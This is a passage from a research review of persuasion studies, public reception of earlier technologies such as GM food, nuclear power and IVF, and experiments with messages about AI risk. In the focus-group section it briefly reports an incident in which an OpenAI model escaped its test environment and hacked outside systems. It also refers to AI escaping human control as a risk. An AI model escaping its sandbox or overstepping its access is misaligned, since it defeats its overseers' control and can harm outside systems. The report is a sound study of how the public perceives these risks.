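| Factual corrections (Wood and Porter) | Beliefs moved towards the facts, with no backfire on 52 issues | Often fades, according to Nyhan | Online surveys; other trials found little change in related attitudes |
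| Campaign contact near a general election (Kalla and Broockman) | 0.13 percentage points, not distinguishable from zero | No clear effect to last | Party labels and heavy competition |
| Campaign contact more than two months before a general election | About 2 percentage points, uncertain | Gone by later surveys | Little competing information at first |
| Campaigns on ballot measures | 3.2 percentage points | Not tested over time | No party label on the ballot |
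| Doorstep arguments alone, on immigration (Kalla and Broockman) | None detected | No effect to last | A contentious issue on which many people had firm views |
| Doorstep conversations with personal stories | 10 thermometer points in Miami; 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations in later trials | At least three months in Miami and four in the immigration trial | Trained canvassers and voters willing to talk |
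| Class on meat ethics (Schwitzgebel and colleagues) | Meat fell from 52% to 45% of larger purchases, then from 51% to 42% in a second study | At least several weeks | Required reading and discussion; assignment not fully random |
| AI conversation about a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues) | Confidence fell by 20% | At least two months | Accurate replies to each person's own evidence |
| AI conversation about policy (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale | 36% to 42% left after a month, for GPT-4o | Paid participants; more claims, often less accurate, persuaded more |
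| AI conversation about a candidate (Lin and colleagues) | About 1.5 to 4 points in the United States and 10 in Canada and Poland, among opposing voters | About a third left after more than a month | Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them |

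## How the public received earlier technologies

Most persuasion trials follow people for weeks or months, but polls on some earlier technologies span decades in which campaigners, companies, accidents and useful products were all influencing the public. People who know more science tend to be slightly more favourable to technology. But the largest swings in these polls came after accidents, changes in energy prices or, for in vitro fertilisation, the birth of a healthy baby.

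### Science knowledge and support for technology

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) compared people of the same age, sex and education within each of 193 surveys. The surveys measured knowledge with short quizzes, asking for instance whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. On average, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz were 0.08 standard deviations more favourable towards science, which would be about two points on a 0-to-100 rating scale with a standard deviation of 25.

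The link between knowledge and attitudes varied by technology and by the kind of knowledge tested. The table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in knowledge on each attitude, calculated from the statistical model's coefficients.

| Attitude towards | General science knowledge | Knowledge of biology and genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | No data |
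| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Genetically modified food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

General scientific knowledge barely predicts a person's view of genetically modified (GM) food, but knowledge of genetics predicts it slightly better. Allum and colleagues infer that relevant knowledge matters most. That seems plausible, since knowing that the centre of the Earth is hot won't help anyone judge GM food. But biology scores also predicted attitudes towards environmental science, and the researchers could not explain why.

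A later survey covered 149,000 people in 144 countries. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that people who knew more about science viewed it more favourably in every country except Morocco. The standardised effect was 0.16. But the measure of knowledge was crude. One of its three questions asked only whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine. The survey also asked about science in general, and someone can value scientists' work while fearing a particular invention.

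Both studies are correlational, and liking science may lead people to learn more of it. Raising everyone's score by a standard deviation would be a huge educational achievement. Even if knowledge caused the whole difference, that increase would win over only about four to eight people in a hundred on a question that splits people evenly.

### Britain's debate on GM food

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially, and it sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?". The debate included more than 600 public meetings and, according to the Open University, drew about 37,000 feedback forms. Because anyone could take part, the organisers also set up ten discussion groups, with 77 members in all, that excluded people who already knew a lot about GM or were involved in the controversy. The groups met once, looked into the subject for two weeks,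 and met again.

The steering board of the UK's public debate on GMOs concluded that the more people engaged with the issue, the harder their attitudes became. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) attributed this to better understanding. If that were right, teaching people about GMOs would make them more sceptical, the opposite of what the deficit model predicts.

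The evidence is too weak to support that headline, because there was no comparison group and the 77 people chose their own reading. *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (Coghlan, 2003) quotes the board's finding that most relied on second-hand accounts of research, "often from interested parties". They probably learned more about the controversy than about genetics. They worried more about the risks, but they also became more willing to accept that GM might bring medical benefits and help developing countries.

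Much of the unease was about the people in charge. Participants cited BSE, the cattle disease, as a case where the government had lacked good advice and been too close to producers. Like the Cumbrian sheep farmers, they were judging officials by their record, so teaching them about DNA would not have addressed their concern.

The open meetings were a poor guide to national opinion. Observers counted five opponents for every supporter or neutral person. McCarthy reported in the New Zealand Herald that an industry body attributed nearly 80% of the forms to campaign groups, a claim the debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, the official independent evaluators, called the process innovative but found important flaws in it. *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared the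 forms with a representative survey of 1,363 people and found much more ambivalence among the general public.

In that survey, conducted by the polling firm MORI just after the debate, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. MORI's *GM Food* puts opposition at 56% in February 2003 and 46% in June. Support hardly changed over the three surveys, so the 20-point fall in opposition was matched by rises in "neither" (up 14) and no answer (up 6). The wider public was apparently becoming more indifferent while views in the small groups were hardening. Some of the drop may come from the questionnaire, since the last survey asked about GM food in the middle of a long series of questions on risk, while the earlier ones were part of MORI's regular environmental polling.

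The opponents still largely got their way. In 2004 the government approved a single variety of GM maize, and its maker, Bayer, then abandoned it. The public was uneasy but not very interested, and a committed minority was enough to make the crop unattractive to sell. This supports Grace's point that people can hold back a technology without understanding it, and suggests that campaigners don't always need most people to make the issue their top priority.

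### What opponents of GM food know

In December 2017, researchers asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then gave them 15 true-or-false questions on science. Stronger opponents scored lower but rated their own understanding higher. Extreme opponents scored about 8 points lower than people with no opposition, on a scale from −45 to 45, and rated their understanding about 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. Among the most extreme opponents, those with lower scores tended to rate their understanding higher.

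The same pattern appeared for gene therapy, but not clearly for climate change, where party loyalty mattered much more. In French and German samples of about 500 people each, strong opponents of GM food again thought they knew more, but their lower knowledge scores could have been due to chance. A large European survey from 2005 found that opponents knew less in 20 of 25 countries.

People who wrongly believe they understand a subject have little reason to take a course in it, but teaching might still change the attitudes of those who do. *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues, 2019) tested this by randomly assigning 231 American undergraduates to three weekly online lessons on either genetics and GM methods or nutrition. The GM lessons took no position on whether the food was safe and invited students to decide for themselves.

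The average attitude score rose from 4.60 to 5.06 among students who learned about genetic modification (GM) and from 4.52 to 4.55 among the others. Those who had studied GM also saw GM food as less risky and were more willing to eat it. A test of automatic associations, which measures how quickly people pair GM food with pleasant words, showed no change.

The two findings are compatible because the survey shows who knows little, while the experiment shows how lessons affect people who complete them. McPhetres and colleagues found that the students who started with the least knowledge learned the most. They found no sign that the lessons worked less well on students with negative views, though with only 160 students in the main analysis, they could easily have missed such a difference. The students also received course credit for taking part, and without that incentive, confident opponents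 would probably never start the lessons.

The lessons may not have worked mainly by adding knowledge, though. Students who studied GM gained about one more correct answer out of 14 than the others, roughly a third of a standard deviation. In the researchers' earlier survey of 677 Americans, people whose knowledge differed by that much differed in attitude by about 0.07 standard deviations. The experiment shifted attitudes by about 0.35, five times as much. Part of the gap could exist because the quiz measured knowledge imprecisely. In the school reforms Arold studied, belief in evolution also rose much more than knowledge of it. The videos may have made GM food seem more ordinary, or the students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The material may also have been less neutral than it sounds, because the researchers chose it to help students answer a quiz that partly covered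 the benefits of GM food.

The students learned how scientists modify a plant, while the British groups read rival claims about whether to trust the result. McPhetres and colleagues also cite older experiments in which researchers told people directly that GM food was beneficial or low in risk, and opinions became more polarised. People may resist an explanation of how something works less than an argument for accepting it. But in the survey of 677 Americans, a preference for natural food predicted attitudes more than twice as strongly as knowledge of GM did.

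### Nanotechnology

In the 2000s, most Americans said they had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre. The few who knew of it tended to like it, so some researchers expected support to grow as more people heard of it.

In a 2009 study in *Nature Nanotechnology*, Dan Kahan and colleagues assigned more than 1,800 Americans to read either two short, balanced paragraphs on the possible risks and benefits of nanotechnology or nothing about them. Among those who read nothing, about six in ten expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, whatever their cultural values. Among those who read the paragraphs, the figure was almost nine in ten for people who favoured hierarchy and free markets, but about a quarter for people who favoured equality and collective action. Kahan's explanation for the earlier correlation between knowing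 about nanotechnology and viewing it favourably was that people who already like technology are more likely to read about it.

This is among the best evidence against Coppock's claim that information moves everyone in the same direction. But the paragraphs contained arguments for both sides, so each group could give more weight to the arguments it found convincing. A one-sided message might have moved both groups the same way.

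The division never developed outside the experiment. Drummond and Fischhoff found no political split over nanotechnology among educated Americans. People may have been ready to divide according to their values, but no party or large movement made an issue of it when companies put tiny particles into sunscreens and coatings.

Religion may have mattered too. Dietram Scheufele and colleagues, also in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009, reported that about 30% of Americans considered nanotechnology morally acceptable, compared with 54% of people in Britain, 63% in Germany and 72% in France. Acceptance was lower in more religious countries, even after the researchers adjusted for national science test scores. Within the United States, the more religious people were, the less they supported the technology. Comparing a small number of countries cannot isolate the effect of religion, and the American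 and European figures came from different surveys. Still, people seem able to object morally to a technology they have barely heard of, so a campaigner explaining advanced AI to a devout audience may meet objections unrelated to whether it is dangerous.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power was popular at first. CBS News, initially with the New York Times, repeatedly asked Americans whether they approved of building more nuclear plants.

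| Poll | Approved | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 1977 | 69% | No major accident |
| April 1979 | 46% | Partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania |
| 1986 | 34% | Explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union |
| July 2008 | 57% | Record oil prices |
| March 2011 | 43% | Meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan |

Americans' approval of nuclear power halved in nine years, and there is little reason to think their grasp of science got worse over that time. Three Mile Island released little radiation, and Chernobyl used a type of reactor that American power companies did not. Even so, it was not foolish to worry more, because the industry had said serious accidents were extremely unlikely. The accidents did not cause all of the decline, since support had already slipped in some other polls before 1979.

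Fukushima had a smaller lasting effect in the United States. Gallup, which asks about nuclear energy as one source of the country's electricity, found 57% in favour just before the accident and 57% again a year later. Support then fell to 44% in 2016, though there had been no new accident. Gallup suggested that cheap fuel had made nuclear power seem less necessary. By 2025 support had recovered to 61%. Pew's question on building more plants shows a similar recovery, from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. In Japan, the newspaper Asahi Shimbun found in February 2023 that 51% supported restarting reactors, the first majority since the disaster.

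The recent recovery in support for nuclear power followed the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Advocates were also promoting nuclear power as a way to limit climate change, and it is impossible to tell from polls how much of the recovery came from their arguments and how much from expensive energy. But supporters had been making the climate case for decades, including when support was falling, which suggests that people took it more seriously once they felt a need for the electricity.

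A policy that needed public support to be adopted can survive after that support is gone. Germany's government decided after the Fukushima accident in 2011 to close all the country's reactors. When the last three shut in April 2023, 59% of respondents to the ARD-DeutschlandTrend poll said the decision was wrong.

### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, had the opposite history. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans said that making "test-tube babies" was against God's will. Critics feared that IVF would harm the children and lead to human hatcheries like those in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. In July 1978, Lesley Brown gave birth to the first IVF baby, a healthy girl named Louise, in Oldham, England.

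A month later, Gallup found that 60% of Americans favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it. More than half said they would try it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child. The 1969 and 1978 questions differed, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the birth. Acceptance kept growing as IVF became common, and in 2024 Gallup found that 82% considered it morally acceptable.

The Catholic Church has formally condemned IVF since 1987, yet Pew found in 2024 that more than six in ten American Catholics thought access to it was a good thing. Catholics who accept IVF can have children they badly want, whereas creationists would gain nothing so tangible from accepting evolution. This fits Mercier's view that people scrutinise their beliefs more when something practical depends on them.

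People can welcome a technology and still object to part of how it works. The public got used to IVF, but in the same Gallup poll, only 49% thought it acceptable to destroy unused embryos, which clinics routinely do.

### Where AI resembles these cases

As with GM food, the public distrusts both the companies behind AI and the government. However, shoppers saw little benefit in a modified tomato, while many people use chatbots every day and find them helpful. Ignorance also seems to have a different effect, since people who know less about AI are more willing to use it. Teaching people how AI works might therefore not reassure them the way the GM lessons did.

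The nanotechnology experiment suggests that AI's small party gap could widen if people start to connect AI with their wider values. But many Americans already have fairly stable opinions of AI, and candidates have campaigned on data centres, so public inattention is unlikely to keep it out of politics.

Nuclear power is the closest parallel for people who fear an AI catastrophe. A serious but limited AI accident might raise support for restrictions more than years of argument would, although polls after Fukushima suggest that the effect could fade within a year. The parallel fails for existential risk, because governments could investigate Chernobyl and change their rules afterward, but they could not do the same after an AI disaster that ended human control.

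The main fear about IVF was that it would harm the babies, and experience answered it because anyone could see that they were healthy. Millions of safe conversations with chatbots may calm people in the same way, but they are much weaker evidence, since the fear is about future systems with abilities that today's chatbots lack. Campaigners will have to explain why the helpfulness of today's chatbots does not show that later systems will be safe.

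Warnings from AI's makers have only partial precedents. In 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg called for a pause in some of their gene-splicing experiments, and in 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division to campaign against nuclear power. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Neither earlier case involved company leaders saying that their main product might kill everyone while they continued to sell it. Listeners may take such a warning as an admission against the leaders' own interests or, like Ben in the earlier example, as a boast. The older cases offer little basis for predicting which interpretation will be more common.

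AI is also changing much faster. American approval of new nuclear plants took about twenty years to recover from Chernobyl, and the technology changed little for most of that time. Someone who formed an opinion of AI from a chatbot in 2023 was judging a far weaker product than the ones on sale in 2026. AI systems may change faster than experience can correct people's views of them, and governments may have to decide about transformative AI before the public has any experience of it.

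## Experiments with arguments and messages about AI risk

Since late 2022, researchers and campaigners have tested messages about AI risk on roughly 15,000 people. People who read or hear that AI could cause a catastrophe usually become a little more worried, at least for a few minutes. It is less clear which message works best, partly because some tests measured changes in belief and others measured only which message people preferred.

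### Opinions before and after a warning

The simplest design asks the same people for their opinion before and after they see a message. In an early example from April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, showed 350 Americans one of seven news items about AI, with 50 people seeing each. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose after every item, by about 4 to 11 percentage points. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The largest rise in estimated risk followed a *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for a shutdown of advanced AI development.

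The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News, whose two items raised concern the least. But *Time* published one of the two items with the smallest rise in estimated risk, about 4 points, so trust in the outlet cannot be the whole explanation. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to show people the same text attributed to different outlets.

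The Observatory also asked people to name three possible causes of human extinction. After seeing an item, about 30% to 52% of people, depending on the group, added AI to their list or moved it up. This is weak evidence of persuasion, because someone who has just read an article about AI and extinction will easily think of AI when asked for a cause.

In Wilson's 2025 pilot, 79% of the 100 participants said they had become more concerned and 81% said they had become more supportive of regulation. They spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey. The questionnaire offered three options for greater concern but only one for less, which may have hinted at the answer Wilson hoped for. Twenty of the participants were his friends and relatives.

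In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

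| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These groups had given similar estimates before the event, so the newcomers were not just catching up with everyone else. Bayes' rule would predict this pattern, since an argument someone already knows is not new evidence. The pattern also fits the optimistic argument's premise that people who have never heard the case for AI risk are open to it. But the numbers are small, and the drop among experts came from only two people. Attendees also rated their earlier familiarity after the event, which may have changed how much they felt they had known.

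The event had no control group, and Soares, the speaker, is one of the study's two authors. Attendees had chosen to come, and on average they already thought catastrophe was about as likely as not, while the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance at 5%. After an hour of listening to Soares, attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey.

In a larger study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues randomly assigned 815 Americans to read one of five packets. Four explained AI neutrally, either in plain terms or in language that attributed human qualities to the systems. The fifth, which 97 people read, contained excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks. The researchers included it to check that reading could change opinions at all, so they compared these readers' answers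 with the ones they had given before reading, not with the answers of people who read the neutral packets.

After reading the warnings, people saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less faith in safety testing. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. The result on society is the most reliable of the three because Hou and colleagues asked the same question before and after the warnings. They asked different questions each time about safety testing and loss of control. If the later questions were harder to agree with, the new wording could have created an apparent change of opinion or hidden a real one.

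The readers may therefore have come to dislike AI more without accepting the claim that it could escape human control. That might satisfy campaigners who want tighter rules, but it would not satisfy those who want people to understand the danger.

The humanlike language made little or no difference to readers' opinions, so campaigners probably don't need to worry much about using words like "thinks" or "decides" to describe a model.

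### A control argument about music

An early survey shows that before-and-after comparisons can be misleading. Grace and Nathan Young had written a set of arguments for AI risk and wanted to know which ones the public found convincing. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published in September 2024, describes their "small and scrappy poll" of about 570 Americans in four rounds.

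Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. One of the eleven was a control. People who got it read only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, although the survey introduced this as an argument that AI might threaten humanity.

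In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. If those who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about six or seven times in a hundred. The ten real arguments raised estimates by an average of about 1.3 percentage points.

People's ratings of an argument are a poor guide to whether it changed their minds. The music argument was the third least effective at raising estimates of the risk, but people rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate of the risk from 26% to zero.

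The estimates also depended on how people entered them. People who chose from buttons, which included "under 1%", gave lower initial estimates than those who used a slider or typed a number. Slider users changed their answers more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Many of these probabilities look like non-attitudes, even if people's general unease about AI is real.

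In the first round, by contrast, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 80 times. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. They did not randomly assign the counterarguments, and the first round was small, so some other difference between the rounds may have contributed. Still, a short reply from an AI company would probably undo much of the effect of a short warning.

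The Harvard audience's estimates rose even though it also heard counterarguments. Soares could answer each objection as it came up, whereas survey participants read counterarguments without responses. A commenter on the AI Impacts post proposed testing whether this difference mattered by adding a response to each counterargument. The responses might restore the original argument's effect, or people might agree with whichever argument they read last.

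The argument from expert opinion raised estimates the least of the eleven, although campaigners often use it. The same commenter offered a good explanation. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction, but the participants' own median estimate was already 11%, and their average was 24%. Those who trusted experts and had given a higher estimate than 5% should have become less worried. Campaigners may do better to say that experts are alarmed without giving the figure. In Wilson's pilot, a text about experts' concerns did about as well as the other three.

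The most effective arguments described human affairs getting out of control, for instance because change comes too fast or because people acquire tools that could cause a catastrophe. Arguments about AI as a rival agent or a second species came next. This roughly fits Bloom and Weisberg's account of intuitive obstacles, since it is easier to imagine people misusing a tool than a machine having its own aims. The ranking is rough because the main round had only about 45 people per argument.

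### Fear and hope

Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, provided better evidence in another early study by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to be in a control group. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. One focused on the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

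The frightening article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it as extremely low.

The results for policy were different. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, although the differences among the three could be due to chance. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

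Johanna attributes the success of the hopeful article partly to its credibility and partly to readers' belief that regulation would work. If that is right, frightening people will not be enough to win their support for a policy they think is useless. The analysis behind this explanation is less secure than the comparison between groups, because the articles were assigned at random but readers' views of their credibility were not. The study also used only one article of each kind, so a difference other than tone may explain the results. Johanna also advises caution, having tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses.

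### Do extinction warnings crowd out other concerns?

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich.

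*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea in three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers collected the data between February and June 2024, so this too is early work. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic, which was either extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style the same across topics, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

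The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If such ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, these effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation. Kalla and Broockman's later doorstep conversations had effects about a third as large, but those effects lasted for months, whereas Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after people read the headlines.

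The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings of AI's present harms, compared with the control group. If the headlines distracted people from those harms, the numbers should be negative.

| Rating of present harms | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
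| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 10 | Not reported | Not reported | +0.14 |
| Their likelihood, 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur, 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the seven effects was negative. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The only clearly significant effect was the increase in February. In the June experiment, people in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

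This is good evidence that a person can worry about extinction without worrying less about bias. But Lennard also complains about what executives and the press choose to talk about. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so a hearing on extinction might displace one on discrimination even if every voter cared about both. The ratings Hoes and Gilardi used could not detect such displacement, because participants could rate every danger highly.

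Some people weigh AI risk against other problems when asked about priorities. In 2023, 26% of Americans disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36% of those who disagreed, or about 9% of the public, said other problems mattered more, often naming climate change. A warning about AI alone may not persuade these people that AI deserves attention ahead of something else.

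### Choosing the best and worst message

The most widely cited evidence against leading with extinction is a message test that did not measure changes of opinion. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans messages on six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

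This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A simple score is the number of times people pick a message as best minus the number of times they pick it as worst. If people see a message 100 times and pick it as best 40 times and worst 10 times, it scores +30. People can't give every message a high rating, so the method is useful for choosing between slogans.

However, the scores are only relative. Each set has one best and one worst choice, so the scores balance around zero. Some theme would have come first and another last even if all 18 messages had frightened everyone or none had changed anyone's mind.

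People may also prefer a message because they already agree with it. Suppose a message about jobs raises the share of voters who worry about losing jobs to AI from 70% to 71%, while a message about extinction raises the share who worry about extinction from 30% to 36%. The second message persuaded six times as many people, but most voters might still pick the first as more compelling. AI Impacts found something similar when people gave high ratings to an argument about music.

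Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on six topics. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about children did consistently well, even among people without children. Trump voters and the oldest respondents were the most receptive to messages about weapons.

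Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message can substantially lower a theme's average score. This happened with mental health, where people disliked a message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. The other two mental health messages scored about zero on average. Other writers might also have produced better messages about extinction, but that theme did poorly in so many groups that wording is less likely to have been the only problem.

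People in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but they seldom connected the danger to politics and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore win the comparison and still not lead anyone to call a legislator.

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) comes closer to measuring political effects. The firm, which works for Democrats, combined survey experiments on more than 1,000 social media videos, run between January 2025 and March 2026. Videos that attacked AI's effects in populist terms raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The report's example script warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises guaranteed work, healthcare and housing, funded by companies and billionaires who profit from AI.

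*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology, objects that the 75% figure has no credible basis. It accuses Blue Rose Research of "optimizing disinformation". Its objection to the figure is fair, and voters who respond to the figure have not necessarily learned anything true about AI. The experiments also can't separate fear of AI from the appeal of free healthcare, and they measured survey answers rather than votes.

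### Company leaders' warnings and a real incident

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes focus groups that the American research firm held in July and August. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Engagious tested a script in favour of AI safety rules on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

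The July script argued that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the August script, the firm replaced these warnings with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and dangers that had seemed speculative in July now seemed plausible.

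The conservatives in July responded like Ben in the earlier example, who suspected that companies were boasting about their products. An incident such as an escape can be more convincing than a company leader's warning because it is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch. It is also evidence of something a model has done, rather than of what the leader claims to believe.

However, Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, so this was not an experiment. The firm also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanising, and openly acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes, or a difference between the groups or in the news, could have contributed to the result. A trial could test the firm's explanation by randomly assigning people to hear the incident or the leaders' warnings, with the rest of the script unchanged.

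Participants in July supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Participants in August heard about policies that included government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a way to shut a model down in a crisis. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement.

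### Messages in favour of AI

Both supporters of AI and campaigners warning about it are trying to persuade the public. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political fund with close ties to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was spending on elections while it and an affiliated nonprofit promoted AI's economic benefits to voters.

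Researchers have tested messages in favor of AI less often than warnings. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for AI. The study draws on the gateway belief model, in which people change their own views after learning that scientists agree. The experiments concerned "socially good" AI, so the result may not apply to systems that could escape human control, about which scientists disagree.

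Engagious also tested an optimistic script, but people did not believe its claims that AI would bring longer lives, abundant food and economic growth, or that it would solve its own energy problem. AI companies might do better, because Engagious was mainly developing the case for safety rules and the companies can afford to test many scripts and keep the best. They also may not need to inspire people. In the first AI Impacts round, brief counterarguments seem to have been enough to make people less worried than they were at the start.

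### Extinction or everyday harms

The disagreement over how to open a campaign is partly about whether reminders of death make people reject warnings about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this effect, and Johanna's trial is some evidence against it. Readers of the frightening article became more worried, and said they were slightly more likely than the control group to look for information about the risks and start conversations about them. However, outside a paid survey, people might avoid the subject by not reading about it.

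The rest of the disagreement is about policy. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that worry about jobs and children will produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. For example, after a chatbot contributes to a child's suicide, a government might require safety tests before release and independent audits, and impose legal liability. These rules would also cover more dangerous systems. They concede that governments might only set age limits for chatbots.

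The Blue Rose Research script shows another way this could fail. It raises fears about job loss, then offers guaranteed work, healthcare and housing. A government could adopt all of this without slowing AI development or making any model safer. If campaigners want a worldwide halt, as MIRI does, worry about jobs may lead voters to support a remedy that doesn't address the danger those campaigners consider most important.

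For moderate safety rules, though, the extinction argument may be unnecessary, because participants in the Engagious groups supported such rules without it. The best evidence that a more alarming message helps is about support for a pause, and it comes from a single article in Johanna's trial. Campaigners can also combine messages. The August script that Engagious tested began with jobs, data centres and children, moved on to the incident, and only then discussed catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that discussing catastrophe would not make listeners care less about jobs, data centres and children.

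### How long the effects last

None of these tests of warnings surveyed participants again later. In Coppock's experiments on other topics, between a third and a half of the effect remained after ten days. If the same were true here, the average gain of 6.4 points at Harvard would shrink to two or three points, and the 1.3-point gain in the AI Impacts survey to about half a point.

Some effects might last longer than that. Petty and Cacioppo's model predicts that attitudes endure when people have thought hard about an argument, and the Harvard audience spent an hour on one. New incidents could also remind people of a warning they had started to forget. But most participants in these studies read a single text in a survey and saw no opposing advertisement afterward.

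There is also little evidence on whether messages about AI risk change how important the issue is to people. At Harvard, agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but that question did not measure where AI ranks among people's own priorities. A more informative trial would randomly assign people to read a warning about extinction, a warning about jobs or an unrelated text. Months later, they would name the two issues most important to them in a survey with no visible connection to the trial.

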